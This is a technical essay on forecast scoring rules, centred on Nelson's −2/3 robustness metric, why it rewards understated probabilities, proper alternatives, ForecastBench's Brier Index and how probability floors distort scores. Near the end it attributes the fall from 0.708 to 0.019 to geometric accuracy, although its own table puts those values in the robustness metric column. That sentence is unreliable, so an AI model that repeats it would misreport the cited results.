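The 2017 paper sets d = 1 to simplify the discussion. One could justify this by noting that each forecast is a single number, however many features the model used to produce it. But the theory does not require it, and Nelson still uses −2/3 for his own ten-dimensional test problem.

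*Coupled VAE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Nelson co-wrote, gives the plainest account of the choice of −2/3. It rejects the harmonic mean (r = −1), the obvious counterpart to the arithmetic mean, which "turns out to be too severe a test", and takes −2/3 from the symmetry instead. It does not explain how severe a test should be. For the five forecasts in the table, the harmonic mean would be 0.005, half the robustness metric.

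A user who wanted a power to suit her own losses would have to derive it another way, for example from her risk aversion. If that coefficient were 2, the power would be −1, which gives the harmonic mean that Cao and colleagues rejected. The −2/3 is best treated as a convention. It usefully lets different evaluators compute the same metric, but a score of 0.3 doesn't show whether a model meets a hospital's or an insurer's requirements.

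### A model that classifies well and fails the metric

Nelson's main demonstration is a simulation that appears in both the 2016 and 2017 papers. It uses two groups of objects, and each object has ten independent features. Every feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the two groups' averages differ by 1 on each feature. A model receives 25 samples, estimates the averages and the variance from them, and calculates the probability that a new object belongs to each group. A classifier using the true averages and all ten features would be right about 94% of the time, so the difficulty lies in learning from so few samples.

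With a Gaussian model, performance improves up to six features, where the model classifies 84% of objects correctly and has a geometric accuracy of 0.63. More features add estimation errors but no correct answers. The tails of a Gaussian fall so steeply that a small error in the estimated centre can leave an object with almost no probability of belonging to its true group. The geometric accuracy therefore starts to fall, and the robustness metric drops to zero with all ten features, but the percentage of correct answers does not reflect these declines.

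Nelson then replaces the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed model, roughly a Student's t with six degrees of freedom, and estimates its parameters from the same amount of data. The geometric accuracy rises to 0.69 and stays there as the number of features increases from six to ten. Classification accuracy reaches 86%. The robustness metric still declines as features are added, but far less than before. Nelson did not try to optimise the tail weight.

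A compact-support model does worst. For some objects it gives the correct group a probability of exactly zero, so its geometric accuracy is zero with as few as two features. It still classifies 75% of objects correctly with four features and 67% with ten.

The simulation is good evidence against relying on the percentage of correct answers, but weaker evidence for adding the robustness metric to the log-loss. The geometric accuracy, which is the log-loss on another scale, also deteriorated beyond six features and was better for the heavy-tailed model. The difference was that the robustness metric deteriorated much more sharply, and the simulation covers only one kind of problem with one sample size.

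### Reported and measured probabilities

A low robustness metric can mean that a model is overconfident, or just that the questions were hard. To separate the two, Nelson's 2017 paper computes each mean twice. The reported version uses the probabilities the model stated for the actual outcomes. The measured version replaces each of these with the frequency at which similar forecasts came true. He estimates that frequency by binning, as in a calibration check, but puts the same number of forecasts in each bin. This avoids the problem in the conclave example, where one bin held only five forecasts. It matters especially for classifiers that are usually confident, because bins of equal width would leave the middle of the scale almost empty.

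In the rain example, it rained on 60% of the days when the exaggerating forecaster said 90%, and on 10% of the days when she said 1%. Her measured probabilities are therefore the same as those the honest forecaster stated.

| Forecaster | Decisiveness | Geometric accuracy | Robustness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 60% or 10% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 90% or 1%, reported | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
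| 90% or 1%, measured | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Exaggeration raised her decisiveness and lowered her robustness metric, so the gap between them widened from 0.15 to 0.56. Nelson plots the reported means on the vertical axis against the measured ones on the horizontal axis. For a perfectly calibrated model all three points lie on the 45° diagonal. If the line through the decisiveness and the robustness metric is steeper than 45°, the model is overconfident, and if it is shallower, the model is underconfident. As a slope this is

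(reported decisiveness − reported robustness metric) / (measured decisiveness − measured robustness metric),

which should be 1. Hers is 3.7. A timid forecaster with the same instrument, who said 50% and 20% on those days, would have a slope of 0.42.

Geometric accuracy gives another diagnostic, the ratio of her reported value to her measured value, which is 0.51/0.63, or 0.81. Nelson calls this ratio the divergence probability. It is equivalent to the log-loss's reliability term, since exp(−0.211) is also 0.81. The slope also shows the direction of the error, which the reliability term does not. But the slope is a single number for all the forecasts, so it can be near 1 for a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

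George, Barrera and Nelson (2020), in *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the method to real image classifiers to see whether it suited problems on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also clarified the definitions so that others could compute the same numbers. They tested two networks, AlexNet from 2012 and the later, much deeper DenseNet, on ImageNet and on a set of traffic-sign photographs. For each pairing they calculated the percentage of correct answers and the three generalised means, in reported and measured versions. They used equal-population bins, and a slope to detect overconfidence. They also had to set a probability floor of 0.005, since a single zero would reduce both the geometric accuracy and the robustness metric to zero.

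On each dataset, all four metrics ranked AlexNet and DenseNet in the same order, so this early test gave no example of the robustness metric changing a choice based on the percentage correct alone. But the test made only two comparisons, between networks of different generations, so it is weak evidence of how often the metrics would disagree for two closely matched models.

### Uses since then

The most developed application is in training variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, each with some uncertainty, and then use them to reconstruct the image. The training loss adds a log-loss for the reconstruction to a Kullback-Leibler divergence that keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard bell curve. The "coupled" version replaces the logarithms with Nelson's generalised ones, and κ controls how far they depart from the ordinary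 logarithm. The aim is to penalise the network more heavily for images to which it assigns very low probability.

The 2019 preprint by Cao, Li and colleagues, also titled *Coupled VAE*, reports the three means for 5,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

| Coupling κ | Decisiveness | Geometric accuracy | Robustness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.3 × 10^−15 | 2.4 × 10^−39 | 1.4 × 10^−79 |
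| 0.025 | 6.6 × 10^−15 | 5.9 × 10^−35 | 9.9 × 10^−81 |
| 0.05 | 7.2 × 10^−12 | 5.8 × 10^−32 | 1.3 × 10^−73 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10^−12 | 7.1 × 10^−29 | 2.6 × 10^−71 |

The numbers are so small because each is the joint probability of all 784 pixels in an image. Taking the 784th root gives per-pixel values, which rise between κ = 0 and κ = 0.1 from about 0.89 to 0.92 for the geometric accuracy and from 0.79 to 0.81 for the robustness metric. The improvement by a factor of about thirty billion in the geometric accuracy is therefore real but modest. The robustness metric got about 14 times worse at κ = 0.025 before it got better. With 5,000 images, this metric depends mostly on the few that the network handles worst, so it could easily change a lot from one training run to the next.

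Training failed at stronger couplings. The loss became infinite in the 53rd pass through the data at κ = 0.2 and in the eighth at κ = 0.5. By the preprint's formula, r = −2κ/(1 + κ), a coupling of 0.5 corresponds to r = −2/3, while the strongest setting in the table corresponds to only −0.18. In this experiment, the power −2/3 was too harsh for training a model, although it works for evaluating a finished one.

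The 2022 version adds a harder test, in which the network starts from corrupted digits. Coupled training helped with all five kinds of corruption. With Gaussian noise, the geometric accuracy improved from 10^−57.2 to 10^−42.9 and the robustness metric from 10^−109.2 to 10^−87.0. The robustness metric that Cao and colleagues use comes from the same theory as the loss function, so it could favour that loss. The gain in geometric accuracy is better evidence that the method works, because geometric accuracy is the ordinary log-loss in another form.

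There are few signs that the −2/3 mean was used between 2024 and 2026, and Nelson co-authored every application described above. His group has continued with the theory more than with the metric. *Variational Inference Optimized Using the Curved Geometry of Coupled Free Energy* (Nelson, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) presents a new coupled autoencoder for photographs of celebrities' faces. Its main result is a 3% improvement, after five passes through the data, in the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. An abstract for a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, *Variational Inference with Heavy-Tailed Distributions using the Coupled Free Energy*, describes the same line of work.

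In *On the uniqueness of the coupled entropy*, Nelson (2025) now calls the Tsallis entropy, and a related one by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, "ultimately unsatisfactory generalizations" because both mix up the width of a distribution with the weight of its tails. He proposes a replacement that keeps the expression −ακ/(1 + dκ) as its power, so the revision does not by itself change the −2/3. It does show that the theory behind the number is still unsettled, even for the person who proposed it.

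Outside this programme, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, use generalised means of probabilities to merge the predictions of several neural networks into one, as Nelson, Scannell and Landau did with their six digit classifiers. The power r then determines how different models' predictions on one question are combined, instead of how one model's results are averaged over many questions. They compare powers by log-likelihood, which is the log-loss with its sign reversed.

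## Does the robustness metric reward honest probabilities?

No, a forecaster gets the highest robustness metric over many questions by understating her confidence on nearly all of them. She would report about 79% for an event she believes is 90% likely, and about 94% for one she believes is 99% likely.

As before, q is the true chance and p is what the forecaster states. Suppose she answers many questions of one kind. Their possible outcomes have true probabilities q_1, q_2, … and she states p_1, p_2, … every time. Outcome j happens in a share q_j of the cases, so in the long run the average of p^r over the actual outcomes settles at

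Σ q_j p_j^r.

The generalised mean is this sum raised to the power 1/r. When r is negative, 1/r is also negative, so she wants the sum to be as small as possible.

1. Moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1 changes the sum in proportion to q_1 p_1^(r−1) − q_2 p_2^(r−1).
2. At the best report no such move helps, so q_j p_j^(r−1) has the same value for every outcome.
3. The best p_j is therefore proportional to q_j^(1/(1−r)).

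At r = 0 the exponent is 1 and honest reporting is best, as it should be for the log-loss. At r = −2/3 the exponent is 3/5, so on a yes/no question the best report shrinks the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to three fifths of their honest value. This holds even when the questions differ, because the average of p^r has a separate term for each question and the forecaster can adjust each report separately.

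Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, prove the same result for a training loss they call α-loss. It is the penalty (1 − p^r)/r from the previous section with α = 1/(1 − r), so the robustness metric has α = 3/5. When r is between 0 and 1, α is above 1 and forecasters lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. At r = 1, they do best by putting 100% on the more likely outcome.

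| True chance | Best report, r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −2/3 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 84% | 70% | 62% | 60% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 79% | 75% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.99% | 99% | 94% | 91% |

On questions with a true chance of 90%, a forecaster who honestly reports 90% has a long-run robustness metric of 0.585, while one who reports 79% gets 0.647. Any constant report from 62% to just under 90% scores higher than the honest one. The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events, since the best-scoring report for a 0.1% risk is 1.6%, sixteen times the true probability.

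The distortion grows with more outcomes. If a classifier with 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet, has honest probabilities of 90% for one category and an even split of the other 10% among the remaining 999, it scores best by reporting 19% for the favourite. Real classifiers tend to concentrate the remaining probability on a few similar categories, which brings the best report back towards 79%.

### Nelson's defence

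In *Reduced perplexity*, Nelson acknowledges that his generalised surprisal is "still a local scoring rule, but is no longer proper". With three or more outcomes, only the log-loss can be both local and proper, so any other power has to give up one property, and he chooses to keep locality.

He also thinks that evaluators make too much of propriety. The Brier score is proper, yet it gives only a finite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that then occurs. In his view, a proper score removes the bias from the average forecast but can leave the rest of the distribution of forecasts too extreme. He doesn't claim to have a rigorous proof of this, but says one would be valuable. The claim is wrong about propriety, because any remaining bias worsens the expected score under a strictly proper rule. However, the Brier score penalises small errors near zero so lightly that a model fitted to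 limited data may keep them.

Nelson's strongest argument, set out in his 2017 paper, is that an improper metric can show the direction of an error, since underconfidence raises the −2/3 mean and overconfidence lowers it. The rain forecaster whose honest forecasts are 60% and 10% can test this by reporting 56% and 21% instead, which maximises her expected score on the robustness metric.

| She says | Decisiveness | Geometric accuracy | Robustness metric | Slope, reported ÷ measured (should be 1) |
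|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 10% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 56% or 21% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Her robustness metric rises, but her geometric accuracy falls, and her slope is well below 1, which shows that she is badly underconfident. *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* (George, Barrera and Nelson) instead divides measured probability by reported probability. By that formula her slope is about 2.5, and a value above 1 indicates underconfidence. An evaluator who reads all of Nelson's metrics together would not mistake her higher robustness for better forecasting.

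### When the metric picks the model

The defence fails if a developer selects the version with the highest robustness metric or trains a model to raise that metric. Both uses have support in the literature. George, Barrera and Nelson describe building the metrics into a classifier's loss function as "a promising future direction". *Use of Student's t-Distribution for the Latent Layer* (2020) compares settings of a coupled autoencoder by the three generalised means, and different settings score best on decisiveness and on robustness.

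Suppose a developer tunes a trained classifier's temperature, a single number that divides all its log-odds. If the classifier is already calibrated, tuning with the log-loss keeps the temperature at 1, but tuning with the robustness metric raises it to 5/3, which makes every forecast underconfident.

In principle, raising the shaded probabilities to the power 5/3 and rescaling them to add up to 1 recovers the honest ones. Neither the shading nor the correction changes which outcome has the highest probability, so the percentage of correct answers stays the same. But the correction works only if the model has reached the optimum, which can't be assumed for a neural network. Someone comparing models from several teams also can't tell which ones need correcting.

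The power −2/3 may be too severe for training. On three small-image datasets, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues found that the best α for most applications lay between 0.8 and 8, which corresponds to r between −0.25 and 0.875. The robustness metric's r = −2/3 corresponds to α = 0.6, which is below that range. In the coupled autoencoder experiments, training worked at r = −0.18 but broke down at r = −2/3.

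There is a case for training on an improper loss when the data are themselves distorted. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021), in *Being Properly Improper*, point out that a proper loss faithfully reproduces whatever distortion the labels contain. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels at random. An image that truly belongs to a category with a 90% chance then carries that label only 82% of the time, and a model trained on the log-loss learns 82%. Training on α-loss gives back the 90% if

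α = (log-odds of the true chance) / (log-odds of the recorded frequency),

which is 2.20/1.52, or about 1.45, here.

For random flips, and any other distortion that pulls probabilities towards 50% without crossing it, this α is at least 1, so the robustness metric's 3/5 would push the model further in the wrong direction. A value of 3/5 would suit data that make events look more predictable than they are, for instance because someone had removed the ambiguous photographs from the test set, but it would be exactly right only if a probability of 90% in the data corresponded to a true probability of 79%.

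### A proper rule with the same power

An evaluator can keep the power and restore honesty by adding a term. If outcome i happens, let the forecaster's reward be

p_i^r / r − (Σ p_j^(1+r)) / (1 + r), for r above −1 and not 0.

The expected reward splits into one piece for each outcome j, namely q_j p_j^r / r − p_j^(1+r) / (1 + r). The slope of that piece as p_j changes is

q_j p_j^(r−1) − p_j^r = p_j^(r−1) × (q_j − p_j).

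The derivative of the expected score with respect to p_j is positive when p_j is below the true probability q_j and negative when p_j is above it. The expected score is therefore highest only when every p_j equals q_j, so the rule is strictly proper. At r = −1 or below, a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then didn't happen would receive an infinite reward, which is a good reason to keep r above −1.

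The added term is the only one, up to a constant, that makes the rule proper. Parry and colleagues describe the general construction and report that it yields every proper rule that subtracts a term independent of the outcome from a function of the actual outcome's probability. The family is well known for positive r. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits it to Reinhard Selten, and Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call it the Tsallis score, after the physicist whose entropy Nelson started from.

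Three powers matter here.

- At r = 1 the reward is p_i − ½ Σ p_j². Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives minus the many-outcome Brier score. The decisiveness is thus the Brier score with a piece missing, a connection that Nelson himself notes.
- As r approaches 0, p_i^r / r behaves like 1/r + ln(p_i) and the added term approaches 1. Apart from constants, the reward is ln(p_i), the log-loss with its sign reversed.
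- At r = −2/3 the reward is −1.5 p_i^(−2/3) − 3 Σ p_j^(1/3).

The next table shows the rewards as penalties, scaled so that a perfect forecast gets 0 and a 50% forecast on a yes/no question gets 1.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log-loss | −2/3 penalty, improper | −2/3 rule, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 35 | 11.9 |
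| 0.001 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 169 | 56 |

The proper −2/3 rule still penalises catastrophic errors much more than the log-loss does, though only about a third as much as the improper version. It penalises slightly less than the log-loss when the outcome was given a probability of 10%. The rain forecaster no longer gains by shading her probabilities, since her average penalty is 2.28 when she shades them and 2.20 when she reports honestly. The forecaster who exaggerates to 90% or 1% gets 3.65.

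The proper −2/3 rule gives up locality, so its penalty also depends on how a forecaster divides probability among the outcomes that did not happen. In the three-way election from the second section, two forecasters gave the winner 50%, one putting the rest on a single rival and the other splitting it between two. The Brier score favoured the second forecaster. The proper −2/3 rule favours the first, with a penalty of 2.64 against 4.04, because it takes the cube root of each probability, which makes small probabilities on losing outcomes add disproportionately to the penalty. With 1,000 categories, these additions dominate. The classifier that gives 90% to the right answer and spreads the rest evenly has a penalty of about 139, nearly as bad as giving 0.1% to the actual outcome of a yes/no question. Honest probabilities still minimise the classifier's expected penalty, but little of the 139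 comes from the probability it gave the right answer, so I would keep this rule for yes/no questions.

Statisticians mostly use the family for the opposite purpose, to limit the influence of outliers. Dawid and Musio show that under mild conditions a single outlier has limited influence on a model fitted with the quadratic score, r = 1, but typically not on one fitted with the log-loss. Lowering r below 0 makes the fit even more sensitive to outliers, so one mislabelled case could greatly change a model trained with r = −2/3.

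### An adversary who reweights the cases

The improper version has another defence, which comes from machine learning and does not depend on Nelson's physics. Write the loss on each case as −ln(p), so that p^(−2/3) is exp(⅔ × loss). Minus the logarithm of the robustness metric is then

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss)), with t = 2/3.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) calls this a t-tilted loss, and calls training a model to minimise it tilted empirical risk minimisation. At t = 0 it is the ordinary average loss. As t increases, it approaches the single worst loss, while negative t gives bad cases less weight. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies its long-run version with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972 in work on sequential decisions.

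The tilted loss is also the outcome of a game. An adversary looks at all N results and replaces the equal weights 1/N with weights w_i of his own, to make the average log-loss as bad as possible. He pays a charge of 1/t, here 3/2, for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between his weights and equal ones. The most he can achieve after paying is

max over w of [Σ w_i × loss_i − 1.5 × Σ w_i ln(N w_i)],

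and this equals the tilted loss. His best weights are proportional to p_i^(−2/3).

The five forecasts in the previous section gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 5%, for an average log-loss of 0.84. The adversary puts 60% of the weight on the 5% forecast, which raises the average to 1.92, and incurs a penalty of 0.58 for reweighting. The net loss is 1.35, so the robustness metric is exp(−1.35) = 0.26. Against Model A, which gave 0.01% to the outcome of its hundredth question, the adversary puts 82% of the weight on that question.

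The game also explains the shading. The adversary chooses his weights after seeing the outcomes, so he can overweight days on which an honest forecaster was merely unlucky. When the true chance is 90% and she says 79%, his weights raise the misses from 10% of the cases to 21%, exactly the probability she gave them. Her shaded report is therefore the honest one for the reweighted cases, and the same holds for any number of outcomes.

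So the robustness metric makes sense for someone who expects real conditions to be worse than the test in roughly this way, and who accepts forecasts suited to those worse conditions. Someone who fears harder questions, but not bad luck, could allow the adversary to reweight only kinds of question that the evaluator fixed in advance. Each kind would then be scored by ordinary average log-loss, which honest probabilities minimise in expectation. With enough cases of each kind, honest reporting would again be the best strategy, however the adversary weights the kinds. Li and colleagues extend their method to tilts at more than one level, and leaving the inner level untilted would give this arrangement.

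### The Brier Index and its correction

A transformation can spoil propriety even when the score underneath it is proper. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, adopted a new headline number in early 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

The scale runs from 0%, for a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, to 100%, for perfect foresight. Saying 50% every time scores 50%. The superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to 70.6%.

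In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score. After a reader questioned this in the comments, they withdrew the claim in an addendum on 5 March 2026 and thanked Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti for pointing out the mistake.

Propriety depends on the expected score, and the expected value of a square root is not the square root of the expected value. On a single question, √((p − y)²) is the distance between p and y, so the index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is the linear score, under which a forecaster who believes 70% maximises their expected score by reporting 100%.

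The incentive to misreport shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score then varies less around its expected value and taking the square root matters less. On ten independent questions with a true chance of 70%, the best constant report is about 72%, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions. Geometric accuracy has the same flaw. Its expected value over N independent questions is highest when the probability reported for each outcome is proportional to q^(N/(N−1)), where q is the outcome's true probability. For a true chance of 70%, the best report is 72% with ten questions and 70.2% with a hundred.

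The correction did not change the leaderboard's order. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the model with the lower average always gets the higher index. On this index, the honest rain forecaster beats the exaggerating one by 61% to 56%. Taking the square root for each question and then averaging would rank models by mean absolute error, and the exaggerating forecaster would win by 77% to 70%.

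Adding questions does not fix the robustness metric in this way, because it ranks forecasts by the average of p^(−2/3), which is itself improper. On one question the metric is just p, so it too favours reporting 100%. As the number of questions grows, the best report falls from 100% to below the true probability and settles at the three-fifths shading.

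## What should happen when a model gave almost no chance to what occurred?

Suppose a model does well on 999 questions but assigns zero probability to what actually happens on the thousandth. An evaluator can let that one answer ruin the model's overall score or count it as one miss in a thousand. People defend both choices as robust, but they use the word in opposite senses.

### Two meanings of "robust"

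To statisticians the word means outlier-resistant: a few odd data points barely move the result. One of their standard tools is the density power divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and three colleagues introduced in 1998. It measures how far a model's probabilities p_1, p_2, … are from the observed frequencies f_1, f_2, …:

Σ [p_j^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f_j p_j^β + (1/β) f_j^(1+β)].

The user picks β > 0. At β = 1 the sum is Σ(p_j − f_j)², the squared error behind the Brier score. As β approaches 0 the sum becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant factor, the sum is the excess loss of the previous section's proper rule with r = β.

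Fitting a model this way balances the gaps f_j − p_j against one another, with weights p_j^(β−1). If the model gives an outcome one chance in a thousand, that outcome's gap has a weight of 1,000 when β is 0, about 32 when β is 0.5, and 1 when β is 1. Larger values of β therefore stop a single "impossible" observation from pulling the whole fit towards it. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) applies the method to tests in which engineers raise the stress on a product in steps and count the failures in each interval.

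Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, apply the idea to scoring rules for numerical outcomes, such as tomorrow's temperature. They call a rule robust if the score of any given forecast is bounded, however extreme the observation. The log score is not robust. If the forecast is a bell curve, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the centre of the curve and the observation.

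In one of their examples, two models each forecast two numbers, which turn out to be 0 and 0.5.

| | Forecast of the first number | Forecast of the second number | Log score, first | Log score, second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper model | 0 ± 0.01 | 5 ± 0.8 | 3.69 | −16.5 | −6.42 |
| Vaguer model | 0 ± 0.1 | 4.9 ± 0.85 | 1.38 | −14.15 | −6.38 |

Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations. Both models miss the second number by more than five standard deviations. The sharper model is ten times as precise about the first number, but the vaguer model still scores higher because its slightly wider curve made the outlier slightly less improbable.

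Bolin and Wallin also build a proper rule that stops counting distance beyond a fixed limit. But the limit has to be the same for every forecast, so it doesn't protect a very precise forecast that misses by less than the limit, even if the miss is many times the forecast's own margin of error. They know of no proper rule that solves this.

With a yes/no question only the forecast can be extreme, and there the bounded Brier score is outlier-resistant and the log-loss is not.

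Nelson's −2/3 mean is designed to be sensitive to outcomes that a model gave almost no chance. *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* singles out errors on events absent from a classifier's training data as ones the metric should expose. On this view, a metric that ignored such outliers would be useless, because they are the most informative cases in the test set.

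### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log-loss was hypersensitive to tiny probabilities and so gave such cases far too much weight. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) considers experiments that compare how well several probabilistic theories predict what people will do.

A theory might predict every choice in an experiment perfectly, except that it gives zero probability to a pointless option that one person in ten thousand picks, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. A single such choice makes the theory's log-loss infinite, so it ranks below a rival that gives every option equal probability. The same error would barely change its Brier score.

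Selten proved that the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score up to rescaling, is the only one that meets four requirements. One of them, neutrality, requires the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q to equal the penalty for stating q when the true probability is p. Log-loss violates this requirement. Stating zero when the true probability is 0.1% has an infinite expected penalty, while stating 0.1% when the true probability is zero has a penalty of 0.001.

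How much the proof settles depends on whether neutrality is a fair requirement. It seems reasonable for a referee who has no reason to favour either of two theories, but wrong for the owner of a dam, who would much rather believe the risk of collapse is 10% when it is 1% than believe it is 1% when it is 10%.

### When the answer key is wrong

Another argument for leniency is that outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues point to mistaken and disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and cite an error rate of 1–5% in earlier work that used an AI search service to settle questions. They also give a worked example of how such errors affect the log-loss.

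1. The true probabilities of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest forecaster knows each one and states it.
2. The record-keeper flips each answer with probability η. The honest forecaster's average log-loss is then ½ + η, where it would have been ½ with perfect records.
3. A cautious forecaster with the same knowledge never goes below t or above 1 − t. Her average is ½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t).
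4. This is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η), where she beats the honest forecaster by 2η − ln(1 + 2η). That is positive for every error rate above zero.

With 1% of answers wrong, the best limit is about 2% and the gain is 0.0002. With 5% wrong, the limit is 9% and the gain is 0.005, on an average of 0.55. These gains are small because near-certain questions are rare in the example.

Faulty records are common in many real test sets. Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 0.1%, and 1% of the outcomes are recorded wrongly. A forecaster who honestly says 0.1% gets a log-loss of 0.077, and about nine tenths of that comes from the faulty records. She could cut it to 0.060 by saying 1.1% every time. The same shading would improve her Brier score by less than 1%, so that score gives her a negligible incentive to shade. The robustness metric is affected most, falling from 0.87 with perfect records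 to 0.33 with the faulty ones, although the forecasts are exactly right in both cases.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise makes scoring rules no longer strictly proper. More exactly, the log-loss stays proper for the recorded answer, but that answer may differ from what happened. If the true chance is q and answers are recorded wrongly with probability η, the recorded answer is "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)q, and forecasting that probability scores best. Limiting forecasts to a range only crudely approximates this adjustment. In the 5% example, the exact adjustment would gain 0.007, compared with 0.005 from limiting the range.

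An evaluator who knows the error rate η can make the adjustment herself by replacing the stated p with η + (1 − 2η)p before applying the log-loss. Honest forecasting is then the best strategy again, and the largest possible penalty is −ln(η), or 4.6 if η is 1%. Paleka and colleagues do not propose a corrected rule, because it would require a model of the errors in each dataset. A wrong estimate of η would bring the distortion back.

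The evaluator should recheck the records behind the worst misses, because the records may be wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives an event a 0.1% chance, and 1% of records are wrong. If the event is recorded as having happened, the odds are about ten to one that the record is wrong. The evaluator should then rescore every model on the corrected answers, including the models whose scores the mistake had improved.

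### A stated zero is a claim of impossibility

The argument for a severe penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose an evaluator initially considers two forecasters equally credible. After each question, she multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The logarithm of the final odds is therefore the difference between their total log-losses. Taken literally, a probability of zero means that an event is impossible, so a forecaster who gave zero to something that happened receives an infinite penalty and loses all credibility. No later success can restore it.

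Someone who believed an event had zero probability would refuse to insure against it at any price. Warnings would not change their mind either, because Bayes' rule keeps a probability of zero at zero whatever the evidence.

The forecaster could have avoided an infinite log-loss by saying 0.01% instead of zero. This would have added only about 0.0001 to her log-loss each time the event didn't happen, and her loss would have been about 9.2 if it did. Neyman considers the harsh penalty useful because it pushes experts to think carefully before they state a very low probability.

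Some zeros, however, come from rounding or formatting rather than from a model's judgement that an outcome is impossible. A neural network that computes in single precision, a common number format, rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1, which leaves zero for the other answer to a yes-or-no question. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores language models that research past events in a news archive and then give a probability to each possible outcome. Any outcome the model leaves out counts as zero, and labels must match exactly, so a model that misspells the winner's name is scored as if it had given the winner no chance.

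### What a floor does

Most evaluators deal with zeros by raising any probability below a chosen floor to that floor before scoring. The floor determines the penalty for a stated zero. The table is based on 999 forecasts that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and one that gave it zero.

| Floor | Penalty for the zero | Average log-loss | Brier score | Robustness metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
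| 10^−15 | 34.5 | 0.140 | 0.011 | 3 × 10^−11 |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | 0.119 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 0.112 | 0.011 | 0.79 |
| 10^−2 | 4.6 | 0.110 | 0.011 | 0.87 |

The forecast of zero adds −ln(floor)/1,000 to the average log-loss, which is about 0.035 with a floor of 10^−15 and 0.007 with a floor of 10^−3. The difference could change the ranking of two closely matched models, but it would not make a good model score like a bad one. The Brier score is the same to three decimal places with either floor.

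The robustness metric goes from practically zero to respectable depending on the floor. At a floor of 10^−15, the single zero contributes ten billion to the sum of p^(−2/3), while each of the other forecasts contributes about 1.07. With N questions, one floored case outweighs all the good ones together once the floor is below roughly N^(−3/2), or 3 × 10^−5 for a thousand questions. Below that point, the metric mainly reflects the choice of floor.

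The choice of floor can also change which model ranks higher. A model that gave every actual outcome 85% has a robustness metric of 0.85, which is higher than that of the model in the table if the floor is 10^−3 but lower if the floor is 10^−2. Its log-loss of 0.163 is worse than the table model's at every floor shown.

A test on real data shows the same pattern. *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the three means for one network, DenseNet, on photographs of German traffic signs, with five floors.

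| Floor | Robustness metric | Geometric accuracy | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.708 | 0.863 | 0.938 |
| 0.01 | 0.509 | 0.832 | 0.938 |
| 0.005 | 0.425 | 0.823 | 0.938 |
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 0.808 | 0.938 |
| none | 0.019 | 0.790 | 0.938 |

Every row uses the same network and photographs, and one or two photographs in a hundred account for most of the fall in geometric accuracy from 0.708 to 0.019. Lowering the floor from 0.005 to 0.001 adds ln(5), or 1.61, to the log-loss of every photograph whose true sign got a probability below 0.001, and less to those between 0.001 and 0.005. The average log-loss, calculated from the geometric accuracy column, rose by 0.018, so at least 1.1% of the photographs had a true-sign probability below 0.005. By the same reasoning, the step from 0.01 to 0.005 shows that at most about 1.6% did.

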